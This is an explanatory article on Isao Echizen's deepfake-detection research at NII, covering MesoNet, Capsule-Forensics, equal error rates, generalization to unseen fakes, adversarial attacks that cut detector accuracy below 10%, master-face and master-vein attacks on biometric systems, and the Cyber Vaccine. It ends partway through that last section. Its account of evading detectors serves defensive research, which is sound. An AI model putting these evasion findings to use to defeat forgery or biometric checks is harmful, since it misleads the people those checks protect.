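# Isao Echizen on the limits of deepfake detectors

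## Who Isao Echizen is and how a deepfake detector works

Isao Echizen is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo. He works on media security, which covers how people forge or misuse images, video and sound, and the technical defences against this. With the speech researcher Junichi Yamagishi, Huy H. Nguyen and others, he built some of the first neural-network detectors for deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with a neural network to pass as real. A detector is a trained model that scores how likely an image or video is to be fake.

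Echizen spent ten years at Hitachi's systems development laboratory, where he worked on image watermarks, signals embedded in a picture that a program can read later. He moved to NII in April 2007 and has directed its Global Research Center for Synthetic Media since July 2021, according to NII's *Echizen Laboratory*, his official curriculum vitae. Much of his work starts from an attack that nobody has yet carried out. In 2018, for example, he extracted fingerprint patterns from photographs of people making a peace sign three metres from the camera. In *The Challenge to Generative AI* (2023), an issue of the institute's magazine, NII Today, he called "the ability to think of new threats that have not appeared yet" vital to information security. The work on fake media also began with a threat that had not yet appeared. NII (2025) dates the project, which Noboru Babaguchi led, to 2016, about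 a year before face-swapped videos began to circulate online.

In *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線* (roughly, "The front line in overcoming fake media in the age of the infodemic"), a set of slides for a November 2024 talk, Echizen (2024) asked whether automatic detection can work reliably when the methods of making fakes vary so widely. Laboratory experiments can test a narrower version of this question, which is whether a detector trained on known fakes can detect fakes of a new kind.

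### Five kinds of facial fake

The same slides divide fakes of the face into five kinds, according to what the program starts from and what it changes.

- Whole-face synthesis: a program generates the face of a person who does not exist, from random numbers (StyleGAN) or from a written prompt (Stable Diffusion).
- Attribute change: a program alters the hair colour, skin colour or expression in a picture of a real person (StarGAN).
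- Reenactment: an attacker performs on camera, and a program transfers the attacker's expressions to a picture or video of the victim (Face2Face).
- Lip-sync: the attacker supplies speech or text, and a program produces a video of the victim speaking it. The slides cite a 2017 system that did this with Barack Obama.
- Face swap: a program replaces the face in a video with someone else's (Faceswap).

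Two programs of the same kind can leave quite different traces. *Multi-task Learning For Detecting and Segmenting Manipulated Facial Images and Videos* (Nguyen, Fang and colleagues, 2019) compared the regions that three programs alter in a video frame. Face2Face altered a smooth area covering nearly all the skin. The other two programs both swap faces, but one altered a rectangle and the other a polygon. A fake may therefore be new to a detector only because the program that made it is new, even if the technique is old. This makes it useful to classify fakes by generation method, meaning the particular technique or program that made them.

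### MesoNet, an early detector

The laboratory's first deepfake detector dates from 2018 and is now of historical interest, but it is small enough to describe completely, and later detectors have kept its sequence of steps. Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018), in *MesoNet*, set out to detect two generation methods: Face2Face, and a face-swapping program that had appeared in autumn 2017 under the name Deepfake. (Yamagishi and Echizen were the other two authors.)

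The Deepfake program used autoencoders, neural networks with an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. The forger trained one autoencoder on pictures of person A and another on pictures of person B, with both sharing one encoder. The shared encoder learned to represent what varies in the same way for both people, such as lighting, pose and expression, while each decoder supplied the features of one face. To make the fake, the forger passed a frame of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder, and pasted the result back into the video. The encoder reduced each image from 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours) to 1,024, which lost fine detail and often left the new face slightly blurred.

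Until then, forensic researchers had often examined the noise in an image, the faint pixel-level grain that editing disturbs. That works poorly on video because video sites and messaging services compress files by discarding fine detail, including the grain. Human viewers look instead for something wrong in the meaning of the picture, but they are bad at spotting forged faces. Afchar and colleagues therefore looked for features larger than pixel noise and smaller than a whole face, a scale they called mesoscopic. They hoped to capture these features with a network of only a few layers.

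The detector extracts frames from a video. A face-finding program locates the face in each frame, and a second program aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place every time. The cropped face, at 256 by 256 pixels, goes into the network. Four convolutional layers each slide small grids of weights over the image and record where particular patterns occur, and after each layer a pooling step shrinks the map. A short final stage turns the last maps into one score for the frame. The detector then averages the frame scores to classify the video.

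Afchar and colleagues built two versions. Meso-4, the network described above, has 27,977 adjustable weights. MesoInception-4 has 28,615 and replaces the first two layers with modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side. Training either one took a few hours on an ordinary consumer computer. The team reported that a single network could not handle Deepfake and Face2Face efficiently, so they trained the same design separately for each method.

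No collection of Deepfake videos existed, so the researchers downloaded 175 forged clips from the internet and added real faces from similar sources. The clips ran from two seconds to three minutes and were compressed to varying degrees. This gave 5,111 forged and 7,250 real face images for training, and 2,889 forged and 4,259 real ones for testing. The Face2Face videos came from FaceForensics, a public dataset that provides each video at three compression levels. For Face2Face, they trained on 4,500 forged and 4,500 real images and tested on 3,000 of each.

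| Test | Meso-4 | MesoInception-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, single frames | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| Deepfake, whole videos | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Face2Face, single frames, no loss from compression | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| Face2Face, single frames, light compression | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Face2Face, single frames, strong compression | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Face2Face, whole videos, light compression | 95.3% | 95.3% |

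The figures are accuracies, the share of items that the network classified correctly. Averaging over a video's frames raised accuracy considerably. Afchar and colleagues noted that theory doesn't guarantee a gain, because frames of one video closely resemble each other. They attributed the improvement to the fact that most footage of faces consists mainly of clear, stable frames, which outweigh the occasional blurred one. They also tried averaging only the frames that a compressed file stores without interpolating between neighbours, expecting cleaner images to help, but accuracy on the Deepfake videos fell slightly, to 93.2% and 95.9%. A clip of a few seconds may hold only three such frames.

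Strong compression reduced accuracy the most. MesoInception-4 misclassified 3.2% of Face2Face frames without compression loss and 18.7% under strong compression, where it was no longer more accurate than the simpler network. NII (2018) announced the detector with accuracies above 98% for Deepfake and 95% for Face2Face. Both figures are for whole videos, and the Face2Face figure is for light compression. The paper gives no whole-video result for strong compression.

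To find out what the networks were responding to, Afchar and colleagues generated images that activated individual units in Meso-4 as strongly as possible. Units that pushed the score towards "real" responded to sharply detailed eyes, noses and mouths, while those that pushed it towards "fake" responded to a detailed background around a smooth face. The most likely explanation, which Afchar and colleagues also give, is that the detector had picked up the blur left by the Deepfake program's narrow encoding. That blur is a good cue for detecting that program's fakes, but a better program could remove it, and nothing in the detector's training would have prepared it for fakes without the blur.

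Even in the year MesoNet came out, a rival detector by the creators of FaceForensics was more accurate. *Capsule-Forensics* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2018), the paper on the laboratory's next detector, lists the rival at 99.93%, 98.13% and 87.81% on Face2Face frames at the three compression levels. Afchar and colleagues had tried to reproduce it but reached only 96.1% and 93.5% at the two milder levels, and they could not explain the gap. MesoNet's advantage was its small size. *Use of a Capsule Network to Detect Fake Images and Videos* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2019) counts 20.8 million weights in a version of the rival network, more than 700 times as many as in Meso-4.

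MesoNet has been influential, but it is less clear that it came first. IEICE's *Pioneering research and social implementation to prevent the spread of fake media*, an award citation from Japan's main society of electronics engineers, calls it the world's first AI method for detecting fake facial videos and says it has been cited over 1,600 times. The paper itself said only that its authors knew of no other method dedicated to the Deepfake program. In 2017, other researchers had published a neural network for detecting tampered faces. JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) traces SYNTHETIQ VISION, the detector that NII now licenses to companies, back to MesoNet.

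### The equal error rate

A detector gives each item a score, and whoever runs it must choose a threshold above which an item counts as fake. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer real items but misses more fakes. Accuracy depends on that choice, which makes two detectors hard to compare, so the laboratory's later papers often report the equal error rate (EER) as well. In their 2019 capsule-network paper, Nguyen and colleagues define the EER as the value at which the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. For a deepfake detector, it is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real items flagged as fake equals the share of fakes missed.

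If a test contains 1,500 real frames and 1,500 fake ones, a detector with an EER of 17% flags about 255 real frames as fake (0.17 × 1,500) and misses about 255 fakes at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. It makes 510 errors in 3,000 frames, so its accuracy is 83%. A detector that guessed at random would have an EER of 50%, or 750 errors of each kind.

Test sets usually contain as many fakes as real items, a balance that doesn't hold in the real world. If only 100 frames in 10,000 were fake, the same detector would catch 83 of them and flag 1,683 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct. The EER is also calculated at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which the experimenter can find only because the test items have labels. If a new generation method produced fakes that all scored 0.3, while real frames all scored 0.1, the EER would be zero,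 since a threshold of 0.2 would separate them perfectly. But a user who had set the threshold at 0.5, based on older fakes, would miss every new one. When accuracy on new fakes is near 50% and the EER is clearly better than that, a misplaced threshold is part of the problem.

### Known methods and unseen methods

Whether a reported figure bears on Echizen's question depends on which fakes the experimenters left out of training. In a same-method test, the detector has not seen the test videos, but it was trained on other fakes made with the same method. In an unseen-method test, the fakes come from a method that supplied no training examples. Only the unseen-method test measures how well accuracy carries over to a new kind of fake. This is one part of generalization, which is how well a detector keeps its accuracy on data unlike its training data.

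Nguyen and colleagues set up both in their 2019 multi-task study. They trained every network on 704 real videos and 704 made with Face2Face, then ran four tests.

| Test | Method that made the fakes | Videos | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face2Face, one person's expressions on another's face | 150 real, 150 fake | Same method, same conditions |
| 2 | Face2Face, a person's own expressions on their own face | 150 real, 150 fake | Same method, harder conditions |
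| 3 | Deepfakes, a neural-network face swap | 140 real, 140 fake | Unseen method |
| 4 | FaceSwap, a computer-graphics face swap | 140 real, 140 fake | Unseen method |

They took ten frames from each test video, which gives 1,500 real and 1,500 fake frames in each of the first two tests. Test 2 is harder than Test 1 because a face driven by its own expressions yields a cleaner forgery. Including Test 2 separates the difficulty of detecting a better-made fake from that of detecting a differently made one. All the videos had the same light compression, so compression cannot explain a difference between the tests.

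By this standard, every MesoNet result in the table of accuracies is a same-method result. Afchar and colleagues trained and tested one network on Deepfake images and another on Face2Face images. The 98.4% is therefore good evidence that a tiny network could recognise the output of one program in 2018, but no evidence about whether it could recognise the output of a different one.

How hard an unseen-method test is depends on how much the new fakes differ from the old. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes training on four generation methods and holding out a fifth, the face-swapping program FaceShifter. The paper describes this as a narrow test because FaceShifter is a single face-swap method applied to footage from the same dataset. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a broader benchmark built to measure generalization, gives scores for both MesoNet designs on 22 generation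 methods, covering face swaps, reenactment and talking faces. The simpler design averaged 47.9 out of 100, ranging from 38.6 to 64.7, and MesoInception-4 averaged 63.8. These scores are far below the original 2018 accuracies, though the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the test data differ.

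## Laboratory tests on compressed video and unseen generation methods

Strong compression lowered MesoNet's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the laboratory's next detector, Capsule-Forensics, had the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues presented it in 2019. It begins with the early layers of VGG-19, a large network already trained on general images to recognise everyday objects, so the detector didn't have to learn basic visual patterns from a small collection of fakes.

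The program crops the face, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it through the VGG-19 layers. The resulting maps go to three small networks called primary capsules. All three have the same design but start from different random weights, so after training they respond to somewhat different flaws. Each reduces its maps to means and variances and outputs a vector, a short list of numbers. Two output capsules, one for "real" and one for "fake", combine these vectors by a procedure called dynamic routing:

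1. For each output capsule, the network multiplies the three vectors by learned matrices and adds the results with equal weights.
2. It compares each result with the sum and gives more weight to those that point in the same direction.
3. It adds them again with the new weights, and the final score depends on which of the two output capsules responds more strongly.

If one primary capsule gets a face wrong, the other two can outweigh it. In a longer version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues show a fake that one capsule missed but the whole network detected.

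### Why compression hides a fake

Echizen's November 2023 slides for a Japanese government study group gave the detector's equal error rates on Face2Face fakes. The table shows these rates beside frame accuracies from the 2019 paper, which also lists an older, hand-designed detector that analyses pixel noise.

| Compression | Capsule-Forensics, EER | Capsule-Forensics, accuracy | Pixel-noise detector, accuracy |
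|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67% | 99.37% | 99.40% |
| Light | 2.67% | 96.50% | 75.87% |
| Strong | 17.0% | 81.00% | 58.16% |

In a test on 1,500 real and 1,500 forged frames, about 10 of each were misclassified without compression, 40 under light compression and 255 under strong compression.

The videos use H.264, a common video format. Roughly, an H.264 encoder divides a frame into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Faint patterns round to zero and disappear. Many traces of face manipulation are faint, fine patterns, so the encoder discards them along with the fine texture of real skin. Light compression here means a setting of 23 and strong compression a setting of 40. The step roughly doubles with every six points, so strong compression rounds about seven times as coarsely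 as light compression.

The pixel-noise detector's results fit this explanation. It matched Capsule-Forensics on uncompressed frames but was little better than guessing under strong compression. Shrinking a picture also discards detail and makes detection harder. In the longer paper, the three-capsule network had an EER of 15.69% on faces of 128 by 128 pixels and 10.95% on faces of 300 by 300. Averaging the scores of ten frames from a strongly compressed video raised accuracy only from 81.00% to 83.33%, probably because the encoder removes much the same detail from every frame.

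### The multi-task network and unseen methods

In all these tests, the training data included fakes made with the same methods as the test fakes. The longer capsule paper covered Deepfakes, Face2Face and FaceSwap, but the detector was trained on all three. Nguyen and colleagues ran the unseen-method test on another 2019 detector they built, the multi-task network, which classifies a face, outlines the altered region and reconstructs the input image.

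An encoder compresses the face into a code with two halves. It is trained to activate one half for real faces and the other for fakes, so the more active half gives the classification. During training, the network sets the half for the wrong class to zero and passes the code to a decoder with two branches. One branch marks the altered pixels and the other redraws the face. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the errors on the three tasks, which is meant to let learning from one task help with the others.

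The researchers trained it only on Face2Face fakes and real videos, all lightly compressed.

| Fakes in the test | EER | Accuracy | Pixels correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face, another person's expressions | 8.18% | 92.77% | 90.27% |
| Face2Face, the person's own expressions | 8.07% | 92.50% | 90.20% |
| Deepfakes (unseen) | 42.24% | 52.32% | 70.37% |
| FaceSwap (unseen) | 34.04% | 54.07% | 84.67% |
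| FaceSwap, after fine-tuning | 15.07% | 83.71% | 93.01% |

Better-made Face2Face fakes caused almost no extra errors, but a change of generation method brought accuracy close to chance. On FaceSwap, a misplaced threshold was part of the problem, since the equal error rate (EER) was clearly better than the low accuracy would imply. On Deepfakes, even the best threshold would have misclassified about 42 of every 100 frames. The outlines stayed more accurate than the classifications, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest using them as a second clue. However, pixel accuracy also gives credit for unaltered pixels, which makes a high score easier to reach.

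The extra tasks did little to improve generalization. An equally deep network without the outlining branch had EERs of 42.71% on Deepfakes and 37.00% on FaceSwap. A shallower network, given images filtered to leave mainly fine detail, had a much lower EER on Deepfakes, at 30.71%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the deeper networks had fitted the training fakes too closely. But the shallower network did worse on FaceSwap, with an EER of 43.10%.

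### What the repair requires

The last row of the table shows the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on data for a new task. The team took ten frames from each of 140 FaceSwap videos and 140 real ones. They trained on 100 videos of each class and used the other 40 of each to choose the best version of the network. Fine-tuning on the 2,000 training frames, less than 1% of the number used in the original training, more than halved the EER.

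Retraining takes little data, but somebody has to know that the new method exists and collect fakes known to come from it, which can't happen until the first fakes circulate. The retrained network still made nearly twice as many errors on FaceSwap as it had made on Face2Face before retraining. Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing it on Face2Face again, so retraining may have reduced its original accuracy. They also don't report retraining it for Deepfakes, the harder of the two unseen methods.

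In *Generation and detection of fake media*, a report on the laboratory's use of a supercomputer in the 2024–25 financial year, Echizen wrote that the group had proposed a detector in 2019 that was robust even to unknown fake face videos. He almost certainly means Capsule-Forensics, because he separately lists a method that detects fakes and estimates the altered region at once, which is the multi-task network. The two capsule papers don't support the claim. They cover an unusually wide range of fakes, including computer-generated scenes and videos replayed in front of a camera, but the researchers trained on examples of each kind. They did test the multi-task network on unseen methods. *Deepfake Detection and Segmentation*, a poster about that network by Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, lists the detection of unseen attacks among the problems it solves, beside the same error rates of 42.24%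 and 34.04%.

### Distorted images in OpenForensics

Early datasets mostly showed one clear face per video, often against a background that recurred in other videos. *OpenForensics* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced 115,325 images with an average of 2.9 faces each, including outdoor scenes and partly covered faces. A program generated new faces and blended them into photographs, and the team kept only those that a simple detector mistook for real. In a study with 200 people, 80 of whom researched deepfakes, participants were 59.7% accurate on these faces, compared with 82.0% on FaceForensics++.

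The dataset has a standard test set, which resembles the training images, and a harder one, for which Le and colleagues distorted the images with compression, blur, noise, colour changes and artificial weather such as fog. A detector had to find every face and label it real or fake. It was scored out of 100 on average precision, which rewards finding and labelling faces correctly with few false alarms. BlendMask, the best detector on the standard set, scored 87.0 there and 53.9 on the harder set. CenterMask's score fell from 85.5 to 0.03.

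Le and colleagues call the distorted pictures "unseen images", but the forged faces in them were made by the same process as those in training. The experiment therefore belongs with the compression results. It shows how much ordinary image damage can affect detection when the generation method stays the same, but it does not test new methods.

### Which pretrained models help

The laboratory then tested the pretrained models its detectors are built on. *How Close Are Other Computer Vision Tasks to Deepfake Detection?* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2023) compared 17 of them. The researchers first ran each model, unchanged, on 100,000 real and fake faces, used a simple program to sort the outputs into two groups without labels, and checked how well the groups matched real and fake. Models trained to classify everyday objects, the usual choice for deepfake detectors, scored between 51% and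 54%; guessing gives 50%. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, scored highest at 64.8%.

After fine-tuning on 26,200 images, 16 of the 17 models had EERs between 13% and 17% on fakes from familiar datasets. The team then tested three of them on 400 images from new sources, and the EERs rose to between 28.5% and 39%. At the standard threshold, the detectors caught at least 98% of faces made by a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. But they flagged at least 31% of the real faces as fake and missed between 24% and 65% of the faces from deepfake pornography. The pornography faces came from the collection that Afchar and colleagues had built for MesoNet five years earlier. Face swaps were well represented in the training data, so a detector can evidently fail on a familiar kind of fake when the footage comes from a new source.

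All three models did worse on the new images after full fine-tuning than when the team trained only a final classifier on top of the pretrained part. For two of them, the gap was at most 2.5 percentage points, or only a handful of images. For the third, SimCLR-v2, full fine-tuning raised the EER from 32.5% to 39%.

A year later, in *Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection*, Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2024) tried a compromise, retraining only the last layers of larger models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses information from all of them to describe each one. Self-supervised training needs no human labels; for example, the model may learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The team compared two self-supervised transformers, DINOv2 and MAE, with two trained on labels or captions, DeiT III and EVA-CLIP, and with a convolutional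 network (ConvNet), the older design that MesoNet used.

The researchers trained their detectors on 100,000 images and tested them on 21,000 others from the same datasets. DINOv2 did best, with an EER of 5.63% after the team retrained 11 of its 24 blocks of layers. It still flagged almost a third of the real images in Google's DFD dataset as fake. The researchers think poor image quality may be one reason, since it can destroy the traces a detector needs.

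The unseen-method test used 900 real images and 3,600 that diffusion models and other repair programs had generated or partly repainted. The training data contained no diffusion images. DINOv2 again did best, but its EER was 27.61%, about five times as high as on familiar fakes. The paper describes a rise from 11.32%, but that figure belongs to a version with only one retrained block. The other eleven set-ups had EERs between 36% and 49%. Results also varied greatly by program. The best DINOv2 detector caught 93% of the fakes from LaMa and 53% of those from Repaint-P2.

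A better pretrained model therefore does help detect new kinds of fake. An EER of 27.61% is a real improvement on results close to chance, but the detector still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images.

### The 96% figure

Echizen's 2024–25 report has the most impressive results. On more than ten large deepfake datasets, DINOv2 reached 96% accuracy with an EER of 4%, against 93% and 7% for EVA-CLIP. The report doesn't say whether the training images came from the same datasets. It describes the same two ways of adapting a pretrained model as the 2024 paper, whose main test used different images from the training datasets. The 4% is therefore probably comparable with the earlier 5.63% and should not be read as an error rate on unseen methods.

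Echizen presents the comparison as evidence that vision transformers outperform conventional ConvNets. But EVA-CLIP is a transformer, and the 2024 paper lists it as one, so the comparison is between two transformers with different pretraining. The 2024 paper also includes a ConvNet, EfficientNetV2. When the team retrained the last block of each model, EfficientNetV2 had an EER of 15.05% and DINOv2 had one of 11.32%, so Echizen's conclusion may well be right even though the comparison with EVA-CLIP cannot support it.

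### GenD and the traces of blending

Other laboratories have had more success with generalization by changing the pretrained model even less. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) introduced GenD, which adjusts only the 0.03% of a model's parameters that rescale and shift the signals between layers. The team trained it on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset covering four generation methods, and tested it on 14 other datasets.

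They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, with 50% as chance. The three versions of GenD averaged 91.2% to 91.6%, while two recent rivals averaged about 88.5%. With the pretrained model left unchanged, the averages were only 71% to 76%, so GenD's small changes added 15 to 21 percentage points. *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an average gain of only 0.65 points from training 9.34% of the parameters instead of GenD's 0.03%.

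These averages include some weak results. Every version of GenD scored below 80% on DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 dataset. Many of the 14 datasets also consist largely of face swaps, so a new dataset doesn't always test a new generation method. Celeb-DF++ is a better guide because it covers 22 generation methods, and GenD scored between 83.5% and 89.5% on it.

The same four researchers later asked what such detectors respond to. Most programs that alter a face finish by pasting the new face into the original frame, a step called alpha blending. Each pixel of the result is a weighted mixture:

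I = M × F + (1 − M) × B

Here F is the new face, B is the original frame, and M is a mask that runs from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors mainly find the faint mismatch this blending leaves, whatever program made the face.

They first tested the idea by replacing the fakes in nine datasets with real faces that they had slightly deformed and blended back into the same picture. They used no generative program to make these images, and GenD had never trained on any like them, but it separated them from unaltered faces with an average AUROC of 97.6%. In another test, they brightened a real face by 10% and pasted it back. The detector's AUROC was above 96% when the pasted face had a sharp edge, but when the edge was softened, the face had to be about 60% brighter for the detector to do as well.

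When the team added blended real faces to the training data and labeled them "real", the average AUROC on 15 datasets fell from 89.3% to 82.8%. When they labeled the same kind of faces "fake", it rose to 91.1%. Blending is an important cue, but it can't be the only one, because a detector trained to disregard it still did far better than chance.

This partly explains why GenD generalizes. A new face-swapping program may be missing from the training data but still end with a familiar step, pasting in the face. The advantage should shrink for fully generated videos, which have no pasted face, and these datasets contain few of them. The explanation also suggests that a detector may flag a photograph that isn't meant to deceive if someone has retouched or pasted part of a face.

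### Thresholds and labelled examples

In his 2023 slides, Echizen warned that many of the detectors, datasets and benchmarks that researchers propose do not reflect real conditions. One difference is that researchers who test on "unseen" fakes often have labelled examples of them, whereas someone who meets a new generation method in its first week has none. For the 2024 diffusion test, Nguyen and colleagues reset each detector's threshold on a separate set of 12,600 images of the new kinds. Yermakov and colleagues never trained GenD on its test datasets, but they used other videos from four of those datasets to decide when to stop training.

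In the 2023 study, the fully fine-tuned ArcFace detector had an EER of 31% on the new images, but only at a threshold of 0.9989. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it flagged 80.5% of real faces as fake. The AUROC does not reflect this sensitivity to the threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank.

A published benchmark also contains only generation methods that existed when it was made, and its fakes do not change in response to new detectors. Le and colleagues came closest to simulating an active opponent when they discarded every generated face that failed to fool their simple classifier, but they did not adjust the fakes against the detectors they later tested. Yermakov and colleagues say they have not tested attacks designed to evade GenD.

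## Experiments with deliberate attacks and with defences

When a detector fails on an unseen generation method, the failure is usually accidental. The developers of a face-swapping program want convincing faces and may never have thought about detectors. An attacker, by contrast, works against a particular detector, or a copy of one, and can keep changing a fake until its score falls below the detector's threshold. If the operator retrains the detector, the attacker can start again. The usual tool is an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberate change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes a model misjudge it.

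In his 2024 slides, Echizen divides fake media into three classes:

- Media clones come as close as possible to the real thing without being real. Deepfakes belong here.
- Propaganda media are images, videos or texts that someone has deliberately edited to sway public opinion.
- Adversarial examples make an AI system malfunction or misjudge.

He also mentions photographers who used telephoto lenses during the COVID-19 pandemic to make people look packed together. Such a picture contains no deepfake traces for a detector to find, because no neural network altered it. The classes can also overlap. For example, a face-swapped video with an adversarial perturbation is a clone to its viewers and an adversarial example to the detector.

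Echizen studies attacks first because he is interested in threats that have not yet appeared. The reporter who profiled him for NII Today adds that knowing how attackers work helps defenders close holes in their systems. In an early example, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Transformation on Computer-Generated Facial Image to Avoid Detection by Spoofing Detector* that three leading detectors missed more than half of the computer-generated faces the team had altered.

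### Attacks on two deepfake detectors

In the book chapter *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory measured how adversarial perturbations affect deepfake detectors. It trained two widely used detectors, XceptionNet and EfficientNet-B4, on faces from OpenForensics, then ran three standard attacks on the test images. All three attacks use a model's weights to estimate which small pixel changes would affect its output most. FGSM makes one such change, while BIM and PGD make a series of smaller ones. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

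| Detector | No attack | Under FGSM | Under BIM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 99.22% | 76.98% | 10.92% | 8.19% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 99.58% | 19.76% | 8.39% | 12.96% |

These results are far worse than those on unseen methods, where the multi-task network's accuracy fell only to about chance. The attacks must also have made most real faces look fake, because accuracy could not have fallen to 8% if the detectors had still classified real faces correctly. The same technique could therefore be used to discredit a genuine picture.

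High accuracy on ordinary images did not predict robustness. EfficientNet-B4 was slightly more accurate than the other detector before the attacks, but FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks, reduced its accuracy to 19.76%.

An outsider would not normally have a detector's weights, so the table probably shows results close to the worst case. But a perturbation made for one model often works on another. Le and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks easily bypassed winning entries in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge.

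The chapter reports no attacks on the laboratory's own detectors. Echizen's slides and the NII Today interview about SYNTHETIQ VISION, NII's licensed detector, also give no results for a detector under attack. Echizen remains involved in the subject. *Editorial for the Special Issue on Deepfakes, Unrestricted Adversaries, and Synthetic Realities* (Echizen, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a journal issue that covers attackers as well as deepfakes.

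Le and colleagues also report a "defense experiment", which tests detectors on the distorted images of the harder OpenForensics test set, not against these attacks. The chapter refers to "unknown generators", which here evidently means the programs that distorted the images. Before fine-tuning, XceptionNet was 75.60% accurate and a version of Capsule-Forensics 73.07%. After the team fine-tuned them on training images distorted in the same ways, they reached 98.68% and 95.99%.

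The researchers then assumed the defender did not know which distortions to expect. They trained another network to imitate the look of the test images and used its output for fine-tuning. This raised accuracy to only 78.93% and 76.30%, and the method required unlabelled images from the test set. The chapter also reviews published defences against adversarial perturbations, including programs that clean an image before it reaches the classifier, but the team did not test them.

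### Removing perturbations with ordinary image processing

The laboratory had tried a cleaning defence three years earlier, on networks that recognise everyday objects rather than on deepfake detectors. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2019) started from the observation that adversarial perturbations are fragile. Compressing, blurring, rotating or resizing a picture disturbs the carefully chosen pixel values but usually leaves an object in it, such as a dog, recognisable.

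The team applied twelve kinds of attack to photographs that four networks had classified correctly. They counted a picture as misclassified if the correct label was not among the network's five most likely labels. On one network, ResNet-18, the most successful attack produced 722 misclassified pictures. After JPEG compression at a quality setting of 80, the network misclassified only 66 of them, along with 29 of 1,000 normal pictures. At a setting of 20, it misclassified 88 of the attacked pictures and 108 of the normal ones. Mild compression removed most of the attack's effect, but strong compression began to damage the pictures.

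To detect an attack, the program makes 38 altered copies of a picture: 16 compressed, 4 blurred, 8 rotated and 10 resized. The network lists its five most likely labels for the original and for every copy. For each copy, the program records whether the label in each of the five positions differs from the original's, which gives 190 yes-or-no values per picture. A small classifier uses these values to decide whether the picture is adversarial. Frequent changes suggest that the original labels depended on a fragile perturbation.

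The best version classified 94.20% of 3,724 test pictures correctly. But 3,124 of the pictures were adversarial, so a program that called every picture adversarial would have scored 83.9%. The paper doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate, which matters most when attacks are rare.

To correct a label, the program counts the labels that the network gives to the same compressed and resized copies and keeps the five most frequent. This restored the original label for 89.91% of the adversarial pictures. Normal pictures kept a correct label in 98.12% of cases, so a false alarm would do little harm.

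Nguyen and colleagues included every kind of attack in the training data and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could look for perturbations that survive compression, and the laboratory has made some. Echizen's slides describe FashionAdv, a privacy tool from 2021 that blends an adversarial pattern into a person's clothes so that programs cannot pick the person out of a photograph. It worked much better than earlier methods after JPEG compression at settings of 80 and 40.

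Cleaning would probably also work less well for a deepfake detector, because compressing a suspicious video to remove a perturbation could destroy the faint traces of the face swap too.

### Master faces and master veins

The laboratory has also studied attacks on biometric recognition, which identifies someone by comparing their face or finger with stored records. A master face is an artificial face that a recognition system wrongly matches with many people. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) found in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that one such face matched 34.7% of the people enrolled in a test, compared with a normal false match rate of 3.3%.

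That result came from a recognition system and a face collection that the team had used to create the master face. The attack rarely worked on unfamiliar targets. In one series of tests, where both the system and the collection were new, only 1 of 48 attempts exceeded the normal false match rate. Physical copies shown to a camera exceeded it in 19 of 24 cases, but for these tests the team had chosen master faces that already worked on the target systems. None of the systems included a program to reject fake faces. In 2023, NII Today wrote that nobody had yet reported a real master face attack.

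Echizen says in his slides that fake-face detectors can detect master faces. Nguyen and colleagues say only that detectors could be used this way. They did not test any in the paper, and they call generalization "still a huge challenge". An attacker could switch to a newer face generator that the detector was not trained on.

Master veins apply the same idea to finger-vein scanners, which some cash machines use. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems*, compared a hand-designed recognizer with three neural ones. The hand-designed recognizer wrongly accepted master veins in up to 88.79% of comparisons, against about 9% for other people's real veins. It accepted some images that did not look like veins even more often, in up to 94.21% of comparisons.

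The neural recognizers resisted much better. On the same database, their false acceptance rates rose by less than four percentage points, to 6.07% at most. On a second database, which they had not trained on, they accepted almost no master veins but wrongly accepted other people's real veins in 7% to 8% of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the images directly to the software, so the rates do not measure how often a physical fake would fool a scanner.

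### The Cyber Vaccine

A detector can mark a suspicious region but cannot show what was there before. Le and colleagues saw this as a weakness and suggested searching a large database for the original picture. The Cyber Vaccine instead hides a description of the face in the picture itself. In *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to do this. The vaccinator makes faint changes only to the area around the face. The neutraliser removes the face from a picture and rebuilds it from the surroundings.

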